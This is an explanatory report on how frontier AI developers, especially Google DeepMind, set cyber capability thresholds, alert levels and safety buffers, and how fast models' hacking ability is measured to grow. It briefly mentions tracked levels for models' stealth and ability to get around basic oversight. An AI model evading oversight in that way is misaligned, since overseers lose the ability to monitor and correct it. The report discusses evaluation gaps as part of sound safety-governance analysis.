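# Safety margins and alert thresholds below cyber capability thresholds for frontier AI

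## Cyber capability thresholds and why a warning level is set below them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will manage the most severe risks from its most capable models. It sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026.

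Hacking is one of the standard dangers covered in frontier AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists cyber thresholds from six members of the Forum, an industry association whose members include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These thresholds are hard to set because the ability to find a flaw in a program helps both those who repair it and those who exploit it.

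A capability threshold is a level of ability, specified in a developer's framework, at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release or use. Developers could instead base thresholds on training computation or the probability of serious harm. Training computation is easy to measure, but a bigger training run does not always produce a more dangerous model. The probability of serious harm is closer to what people care about but much harder to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum treats ability as the workable compromise, and ability is the most common basis for cyber risk thresholds.

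### From a test to a release decision

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the first step toward releasing each new frontier model to outside users is a full assessment against the CCLs, although small releases to trusted testers can be exempt. Each full assessment is an evaluation round, and the time or progress between two rounds is the interval.

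Each round of testing centers on early warning evaluations, which are meant to show how close a model is to a threshold. For cyber capabilities, these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into an isolated system and retrieve hidden text, or cyber ranges, which simulate a whole network. A bare model does poorly at either, so testers use prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) or more computing time to get its best performance, a process called elicitation. They usually place the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Experts then weigh the scores together with other evidence, since one test is rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

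If the model has reached a CCL for misuse, Google builds safeguards against that misuse, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying its users. Google then estimates the remaining risk and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safeguards, the risk estimate and the safety case before external release. If other public models are as capable and less protected, Google may judge that its own release adds little danger. If the model has reached no threshold, none of these extra steps applies.

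Models can also change after a round of evaluation. After Google further trains a model it has already assessed, it runs lighter checks and decides whether the gain is large enough to warrant a new full assessment.

### The thresholds as they stand

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated April 17, 2026, has one cyber CCL, Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI.

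OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is at High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at Critical if it can find and build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Zero-day exploits are attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. These definitions may change, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework.

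Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy SB 53, which it says sorts models into capability tiers. It also released one 2026 model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk cyber tasks, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with those safeguards lifted.

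Google and OpenAI describe their thresholds by what an attacker could achieve in the world, but tests produce scores, so somebody has to decide which score corresponds to "severe scale" or to "many hardened systems". A threshold can instead be set on something testers measure directly, such as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has a cyber tier that begins when a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Somebody still has to judge that the danger starts at eight hours.

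### The inability argument

If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning, that a model is safe to release because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question, is called an inability argument.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability is attractive because it does not rely on safeguards. Users can find ways around refusals, and monitoring can miss misuse. A model that truly cannot build a working exploit will not build one for a persistent user, or for someone who has stolen a copy and removed its safeguards.

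A test result describes one version of a model on one day, with one scaffold and one compute budget. But the conclusion that the model is below a threshold has to hold for months, until the developer tests again, and for everyone who uses the model, including people with better tools than the testers had. Google's ordinary safety measures still apply to a model below the thresholds, but the company does not require a safety case for it, so an error in the capability finding may go uncorrected until somebody misuses the model.

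Developers therefore have reason to stop relying on the argument somewhat before a model reaches the threshold. The distance they keep between measured capability and the threshold is the safety margin, which Google calls a safety buffer. One way to keep this margin is to set an alert threshold below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind calls its alert threshold a warning level, and sets it below a critical capability level (CCL) to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

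### What the margin has to cover

Four things can go wrong between a reassuring test and the next one, and a margin has to leave room for each.

The most obvious reason to set a warning level below the threshold is that the developer keeps training between rounds of testing, and a new version can pass the threshold before anyone runs the full set of tests again. This progress is often measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. METR's hypothetical developer runs light tests at every doubling of effective compute and normally repeats the full assessment of its best released model at least every six months.

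Testing more often can shrink this part of the margin because it leaves less progress to cover between tests, but Anthropic's early experience suggests that measurements get worse if testers have to hurry. Anthropic's first policy called for full assessments every three months. In October 2024, the company changed this to every six months or every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

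A released model can also become more dangerous without being changed, because users write better scaffolds, buy more computing time and share what works. They can keep trying for as long as they have access, whereas the developer's testers have a deadline. Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations before October 2024 had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts), though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low.

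Measurement error can also make a score too high or too low. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may solve a public challenge because the solution was in its training data, and that cyber ranges can be unrealistic because no defenders are present. Both faults tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is, which can lead a developer to apply safeguards before they are needed. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and only this kind of error uses up the safety margin. Saturation is a separate problem, in which models solve almost all of a test. The test then no longer distinguishes between stronger models, so a developer cannot use it to judge how far a model is from the threshold.

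The last item is time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in August 2026 shows some of the work involved. On August 7, the company decided that the model might be at the Critical level and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to better-protected environments.

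A developer can do without this margin for an unreleased model if it delays release until the safeguards are ready. Delay helps much less with a model that customers already use, and not at all with one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public, because nobody can recall them. A developer can also start work on safeguards without waiting for a warning. In late 2025, OpenAI described planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High capability level.

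The total safety margin is hard to quantify. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scaling between a tested model and a threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced that figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change test results. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

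### Warning levels, doubtful results and lower tiers

Frameworks contain two other devices that are easy to mistake for a warning level. An invented case helps to separate them.

Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 hacking tasks. Its experts judge that a model able to solve 80 would need strong safeguards, so 80 is the capability threshold. They expect a model to gain at most 15 tasks, for any reason, before the next round of testing, so they set a warning level at 65. They think any score could be off by about three tasks. They also judge that a model able to solve 40 could help petty criminals, so they require identity checks on users of any model that scores 40 or higher.

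A model that solves 50 tasks enters a lower formal tier, which exists because a lesser harm is already possible and which carries its own duties, in this case the identity checks. A model that solves 68 gets the identity checks and also sets off the warning. The developer can still release it without the strong safeguards, but it examines the model more closely and starts building those safeguards because the next version may need them. A model that solves 78 is probably below the threshold of 80, but with an error of three tasks the developer cannot be sure, so it treats the model as though it had reached 80 and applies the strong safeguards now. A decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold because the evidence does not exclude it is called a "cannot rule out" finding.

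These differ in what would lead the developer to revise them. If models start improving faster, the developer should lower the warning level from 65, but the tier should stay at 40 because a model with that score makes petty crime no easier than before. A more accurate test might clear the model that scored 78, but it would not change the tier either.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are warning levels. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and draws up a response plan, which may or may not include the full safeguards. OpenAI's August 7 decision about Astra was a "cannot rule out" finding. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, OpenAI concluded after more testing that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

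OpenAI's High level is a tier with its own safeguard requirements. A model can reach High and still be far from Critical, so reaching High is poor evidence that Critical is close. In version 3.1, Google added lower tiers, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of misaligned models. Google has set none for cyber, so the alert threshold is the only formal line below Cyber Uplift Level 1.

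## How Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold works

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google checks a model against the cyber alert threshold during a full assessment, called a critical capability assessment. It runs one before the first external release of each new frontier model, so the time between assessments depends on how often Google releases new models. Versions that come mainly from the same foundational training run count as one model, and an updated version does not automatically get a full assessment.

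### From the first test to a response plan

For an updated version, Google first makes a quicker comparison with the last version it fully assessed. It usually does this after post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. Staff look at the new version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and at the kinds of data it handles. They may also run light versions of the cyber tests. Google requires a new full assessment only if the version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the model's risk.

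The second condition makes some sense, because the closer a model is to the CCL, the less it has to improve to reach it. But Google can apply the condition well only if it knows how close the earlier version was to the CCL, and general benchmarks could miss an improvement only in hacking.

In a full assessment, testers try to approximate what outsiders are likely to build with the model, and Google compares the evidence with the alert threshold. In version 3.1, the threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so it does not have to be a score.

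If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the decision about whether a model has reached the CCL includes a second margin, for weaknesses in the tests and in the company's understanding of how attacks happen. This margin is the basis for a "cannot rule out" finding, and it is separate from the margin that the alert threshold leaves for future progress.

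The review leads to a response plan, which prepares for future models that may reach the CCL. Google expects most plans to centre on safeguards against theft of the model's weights and misuse of the released model. It may wait until a model reaches the CCL to choose specific safeguards, which reduces the benefit of an early warning. The framework sets no deadline for the plan and does not require Google to publish it. Meanwhile, Google can release the model without a safety case if it is still below the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro was in this position in November 2025, and Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

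Every new frontier model gets the full tests before general release, so the alert matters most for what those tests do not cover. That includes updated versions that get only the quick comparison, models that Google employees use before release, and capability gains that users get later from better tools.

### The tests behind the cyber alert

Google DeepMind uses a study of real attacks to interpret its cyber tests. Staff took more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware attacks, espionage by states and self-spreading worms. They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two specialists per case to estimate the cost of each phase. They also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google DeepMind uses the test results to judge how much a model would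 reduce the cost of a high-impact attack.

The main test is the "key skills" benchmark. To design it, staff used threat intelligence and expert advice to choose a representative set of attacks, then worked out which skills an attacker would need. They arrived at four areas:

- reconnaissance, which means finding information and applying it to an attack
- tool development, which means writing specialised hacking software
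- tool usage, which means using common and specialised tools for routine steps
- operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an operation

Google DeepMind and an outside partner built 50 challenges across these areas, 12 of them hard. Each challenge in this first set, called v1, covers one bottleneck in an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The model works inside a scaffold that prompts it to make and revise plans. It can run system commands and Python scripts and search the web. Testers give it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and count the challenge as solved if the model finds the hidden text at least once.

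Counting a challenge as solved after a single success is cautious. This is reasonable when an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, but less realistic when a failed attempt would alert the defenders. It also makes the score depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of independent attempts has about a 10 percent chance of solving the challenge in ten attempts, but about an 87 percent chance in 200. Outsiders would need to know how many attempts each model had before comparing two scores closely.

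Cybersecurity experts review the runs before Google DeepMind concludes whether a model has reached the CCL, so the score alone does not decide the result. In the Gemini 3 Pro tests, for example, the model solved two hard challenges through unintended shortcuts. The experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved both as intended, and counted both as solved.

Google DeepMind expected the first set to become too easy for models, so it commissioned a harder one, v2, from the same partner. Its 13 challenges simulate whole attacks. A model might have to scout a network, exploit a vulnerability, map what lies behind it and then exploit a second vulnerability. Combining these skills is much harder than using one alone. A model with a 50% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four in only one of 16 attempts on average.

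In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the v1 results put the model over the alert threshold, and the v2 results supported the conclusion that it was still below the CCL. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard v1 challenges and completed none of the v2 challenges, so the two sets measure little of the wide range of ability between them.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a theoretical model to show why this could matter. If a danger threshold lies in an untested gap between two well-tested ranges, evaluators have no chance of detecting that an AI model has crossed it until the AI model reaches the second range. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether the cyber CCL lies in such a gap. Scores for partial progress through the v2 challenges would help, but the report gives only the end-to-end result.

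Google DeepMind does not appear to have published the numerical level that triggers the cyber alert. None of the four framework versions contains one, and the Gemini 3 Pro report says only that the model met the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, and the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. If the alert depended on this score alone, the level would be 6 or lower. But even that estimate is uncertain, because Google DeepMind has since retired other cyber tests and revised its method.

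### How the rule changed from 2024 to 2026

Over four versions, Google became more precise about its procedure and less precise about the size of the margin.

| Framework version | When Google tests | What sets off the alert | If the model is still far from the CCL | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Aims to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | A specific "pass" condition on the early warning evaluations | No separate rule | Google holds deployment or development, or adds protocols such as more precise tests |
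| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and when a model may show an exceptional gain | A specific alert threshold on the evaluations | The response plan may add further capability assessments | The response plan may include a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | For the first external release, and after a material gain in performance | Alert thresholds for the evaluations | The response plan may add further capability assessments | No mention of a hold in the response plan |
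| 3.1, April 2026 | Before the first external release, and after a material gain that could undermine the earlier risk judgement | Alert thresholds that may draw on evaluations, expert views and other information | The response plan may change the alert threshold, if risk also remains acceptable | No mention of a hold in the response plan |

In version 1.0, Google tied the safety margin to the interval between evaluations. A footnote defined early warning evaluations as tests that Google was confident a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. For example, if a model would reach the CCL at 60 units of effective compute, it should pass the warning tests by 10 units. A model that still failed them would have to be below 10 units, so the next round of tests, after a sixfold increase, would come before it reached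 60. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

These figures were aims, and Google could not know in advance where the 60 units lay. But the figures let outsiders check whether Google tested that often and whether the warning tests were easy enough to leave a sixfold gap.

Google removed both figures in version 2.0 without replacing them. That version introduced the name "alert threshold" and allowed Google to test more often, or to adjust the threshold, if fast progress made the buffer inadequate. Google wrote in version 1.0 that it "would" impose a hold or take additional measures, whereas under version 2.0 a response plan "may" involve a hold on deployment or development.

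In version 3.0, Google committed to a risk assessment for the first external release of each new frontier model. This trigger is more visible, since outsiders can at least see whether a model came with a published report. However, a release date is little indication of how much a model has grown since the last test, which the old interval measured. Google wrote that it also carries out parts of the assessment throughout development. The description of response plans no longer includes the explicit hold, but the internal review of a model at the CCL can still block its release.

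In version 3.1, Google described the quick comparison in more detail and added the second condition for a new full assessment. It removed a statement that reassessments would continue until Google retired a model or released a more capable one. It also allowed the alert for every CCL to rest on evidence other than evaluation scores, which version 3.0 had explicitly allowed only for automated AI research.

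Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and they concluded that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. A safety buffer with no stated size is hard to check for the same reason. The scores measure written commitments, and Google may have a more exact rule that it hasn't published. If so, publishing it would let outsiders check whether Google follows it.

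### The safety buffer inference

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold for a critical capability level (CCL), the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach that CCL. It tests at a "fixed cadence" and when it detects a significant jump in capability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains the reasoning behind this approach. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes the company's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. Developers must prepare for severe harm before it happens, but strong safeguards are expensive and can get in the way of useful work, so the paper proposes applying them when the risk justifies them. Developers also cannot test their models constantly. A buffer, measured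 in effective compute or months, lets them postpone the expensive safeguards and still have time to prepare.

The inference depends on at least four premises, and the first is that progress is steady. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps if inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. They explicitly do not assume any limit on progress per month, because AI may speed up AI research. Their assumption therefore fits the version 1.0 interval, which Google stated partly in effective compute, better than it fits a fixed interval of months. A six-month interval has to cover growth of about 2.4 times if effective compute grows sixfold in a year, and sixfold growth if it grows 36-fold.

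Gradual progress in general ability can also sharply raise a model's success rate at a particular kind of attack. In the earlier four-stage example, a model that improves from 50 to 90 percent at each stage goes from completing about 6 percent of whole attacks to about 66 percent. Testers who measured only whole attacks would see a sudden jump, even though each skill had improved smoothly. This is an argument for basing the warning on separate skills, as Google DeepMind did with v1.

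The inference also depends on knowing the length of Google DeepMind's cadence, which neither the model card nor version 3.0, the framework in force at the time, gives. An outsider therefore cannot compare the buffer with the progress it has to cover. Version 3.1 does not help much. Its glossary places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which fits poorly with the sixfold gap Google once intended.

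The buffer also depends on good elicitation, because it is applied to measured ability. In the earlier invented example, the developer set its capability threshold at 80 solved tasks and its warning level at 65, to allow for a gain of 15. If weak elicitation makes a model that could solve 67 tasks score 64, the developer gets no warning. A gain of 15 then takes the model to 82, past the capability threshold, even though the developer forecast the gain correctly.

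Finally, the test has to track the CCL, which Google defines by harm rather than by a score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways a safety buffer can fail. The gap between the warning ability and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so a model crosses it between tests. Or the dangerous ability may arrive without the warning ability, and then testing more often would not help. For cyber, the second failure could happen if attackers gained most from a skill outside the benchmark's four areas.

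A more immediate limitation is that the inference applies only to a model below the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind's models had already passed the one for cyber. Google DeepMind did extra cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it was still below the CCL. That result supported the model's release, but it did not justify the same inference about models developed before the next test. To make that inference again, Google DeepMind would need a new alert threshold between the old one and the CCL.

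### Changing the threshold in response to an alert

Version 3.1 lets Google set such a level. If Google judges that a model still poses an acceptable risk and is "distant" from the CCL, it can respond to the alert by changing the alert threshold to keep the buffer the right size. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the option for a model still far from the CCL was to add more capability assessments. Those versions also let Google adjust the threshold when fast progress made the buffer inadequate, but the natural adjustment then is downward, to get an earlier warning. The new clause covers models that set off the alert too early.

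The case for the clause is that a badly placed alert stops being useful. Google has to choose the threshold before it knows exactly how test scores relate to real attacks. If a model solves almost all the v1 challenges and experts still find it far from the CCL, every later model will probably set off the same alert, so it won't show which of them is closer to the CCL. Moving the threshold to a harder test would make the alert useful again. And if alert thresholds are supposed to sit just below CCLs, a model that reaches one while still far from the CCL is evidence that Google set the threshold too low.

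A model reaching the alert threshold could also be evidence that the experts are wrong about its distance from the capability threshold. The clause lets Google favour its experts' judgement over the warning just when the warning has become inconvenient. Google sets the alert threshold, and it decides both whether the model is distant and whether to move the threshold. It has not published the alert threshold's level, so outsiders would not notice a change unless Google announced it, which the framework does not require.

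Whether Google is justified in changing the warning level depends on what it has learned. In the invented case, a model scores 68 and sets off the warning at 65. If experts then discover that a dangerous model would have to solve 95 tasks, rather than 80 as they had believed, the developer can move the warning level to 80 and keep its 15-task margin. But if the capability threshold is still 80, moving the warning level to 75 would leave a margin of only five tasks. A model could then score 74 without setting off a warning and reach 89 before the next round of testing. The change to 75 isn't justified by the first model being "distant" from the threshold on the day of the test, because the margin exists to cover capability gains after the test.

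A sound recalibration therefore needs new evidence about where the CCL lies on the test or how fast models improve. Google could publish that evidence with the old and new levels. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change to any framework is a legitimate adaptation or a weakening of commitments without change logs and reasons. Version 3.1 has a change log, but it doesn't list the new clause separately. The closest entry is "more detail on our risk management process".

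In November 2025, five months before the clause appeared, Google DeepMind left the cyber alert in place for Gemini 3 Pro and used the harder v2 challenges to check how far the model was from the CCL. This approach preserves the record of the first warning, but a second one is still needed.

### Tracked capability levels

According to an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google added tracked capability levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 of the framework to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. The TCL for misaligned models covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to work out the circumstances it is running in and get around basic oversight.

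A TCL creates firmer duties than an alert threshold. When a model reaches the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, Google must take much the same steps before external release as for a CCL, but it does not have to write a safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member, welcomes TCLs as good practice but criticises Google for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

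The lack of a TCL for cyber leaves a larger gap than in 2024. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 had a second cyber CCL, for models that could automate attacks on organisations with weak security, but Google dropped it in version 3.0. A model with that ability might cause a great deal of ordinary crime without reaching Cyber Uplift Level 1. It might still set off the alert, but Google would decide what response to include in the plan.

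Google wrote in April 2026 that it might add TCLs for other risks as its understanding of the threats developed. Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included separate TCL assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control. Its cybersecurity chapter contained only a CCL assessment.

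## How much models improve between evaluation rounds

A safety margin has to cover the progress models make between evaluation rounds. That progress depends on how fast models are improving and on the rule that starts a new round. Developers choose the rule but can only estimate the pace, and estimates of the pace for cyber capabilities have changed a lot within a few months.

### Three ways to set the interval

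A developer can start a new evaluation round after a fixed time, after a fixed increase in effective compute, or when it detects a jump in a model's general ability. It can also combine these rules, as Google did in 2024 with effective compute and months of fine-tuning.

Calendar time is the easiest measure to check, since anyone can count the months between two published assessments. It also covers gains from every source, because the test falls on the same date whether a model improved through fine-tuning or a larger training run. But a calendar rule doesn't limit how much models improve between tests. If models start improving twice as fast, they make a year's progress at the old pace in six months. A margin that used to be large enough is then too small, even if the developer tests on schedule.

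Effective compute deals with this problem, at least in principle, because it also counts gains from better algorithms. Anthropic has called these gains "compute multipliers", according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If progress speeds up, the next test comes sooner. For example, a developer that tests at every fourfold increase would test about every nine months if effective compute grew sixfold a year, and about every five months if it grew 36-fold a year.

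The main weakness of effective compute is that the multipliers are hard to measure. A developer can look up how much computation it used, but it has to infer the value of a better algorithm from benchmark results, and the estimate depends on the benchmark. This matters most for post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. If reinforcement learning takes up 5 percent of a developer's training computation and the developer increases it fivefold, total computation rises by only 20 percent. That is far too little to call for a new evaluation round, although the model may have become much better at long tasks. Counting multipliers should fix this, but a single figure for effective compute can't reflect that the same technique might be worth a doubling of computation for general knowledge and a tenfold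 increase for finding software flaws.

A rule based on detected jumps avoids the conversion, because the developer runs quick tests on each version and orders a full round if the scores rise enough. It can catch gains from post-training that a compute rule misses, but it works only if the quick tests track hacking ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks, shows how much the choice of test matters. It compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On short, well-defined tasks, average success rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks, from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51 to 52 percent in evasion. On long scenarios that require a whole attack, average success rose from 27 to 59 percent. A developer that used only the short tasks for its quick tests would have seen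 a modest improvement and might have skipped the full round.

Small gains can also add up. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, four updates that each add 20 percent will roughly double the model's ability without any single large jump. Google avoids this by comparing an updated version with the last one it fully assessed.

Even with good data, people can disagree about whether a jump has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic watches that capability closely, and there is no obvious reason to expect cyber to be easier to judge.

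Re-evaluating as soon as either the time rule or the compute rule is met avoids some of these failures. A six-month rule would catch a post-training gain that the compute estimate missed, and a compute rule would shorten the wait if progress sped up. The developer still has to decide how much improvement to allow for between rounds, which requires measuring how fast models improve.

### The measured pace of cyber progress

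The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete without help. Its method comes from METR, which introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A stricter success rate, such as 80 percent, gives a shorter time horizon.

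AISI uses narrow, self-contained tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and web exploitation. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks it uses for time horizons and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Each model works in a simple scaffold and may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each point in time to get a doubling time.

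AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of tasks models could complete with 50 percent success rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, a doubling time of at most about eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised this pace upward. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the 80 percent time horizon (the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time) had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. Part of the difference may come from the choice of period, because the earlier series also included 2023, when progress was slower.

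Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than both trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were too short. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The newest published rate, 4.7 months, therefore excludes the models a developer would most want to know about.

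The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI dropped each model in turn from the pre-Mythos data, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check didn't vary the tasks, and a different set of long tasks could give a different estimate.

Estimates from outside government are similar for recent years. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five existing cyber benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every five months over roughly five years of model releases. A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities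 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Estimates for the period since 2024 are within about a month of each other, while those that reach further back differ by a factor of two. Estimates of how long a task models can handle differ much more. In mid-2025, Peters put the best models at six minutes for 50 percent success, and AISI put them at over an hour. Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, two models from early 2026, at about three hours. Combining Peters's six minutes with the Lyptus figure would imply that ability grew thirtyfold in about eight months, or doubled every seven weeks, far faster than the trend in either study. Most of that difference must come from method. Peters, in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), listed single-shot runs among the limitations of the earlier work, whereas Lyptus gave models a budget of two million tokens.

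A developer can rely more on these doubling times than on the time horizons themselves. If experts estimate that every task takes a human twice as long as it really does, every time horizon comes out twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. If the error grows with the length of the task, the doubling time is wrong too, and AISI has only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

METR's results for software are the natural comparison, because METR has used the method longest. It originally estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In January 2026, METR increased the number of long tasks in its test suite from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80 percent time horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months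 with Mythos Preview included. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It links this pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

### Why progress in coding carries over to hacking

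Software and cyber ability probably grow at similar rates because the work is similar. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles software development. A programmer fixing a bug reads unfamiliar code, guesses what is wrong, runs the program to check and tries again. Someone looking for an exploit does much the same. Both kinds of work also suit reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether the code passes its tests or whether the exploit gave access. Training a model to be a better coding agent is therefore likely to make it better at hacking too, even if it is never trained on hacking.

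Matching growth rates are weak evidence for this, because general improvements in reasoning could drive both. Models' behaviour during attacks is more direct evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that two OpenAI models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools when AISI tested them in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier cyber ranges. Good software engineers work in the same way. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for coding, also tied with a general-purpose model for the top result in the Lyptus study.

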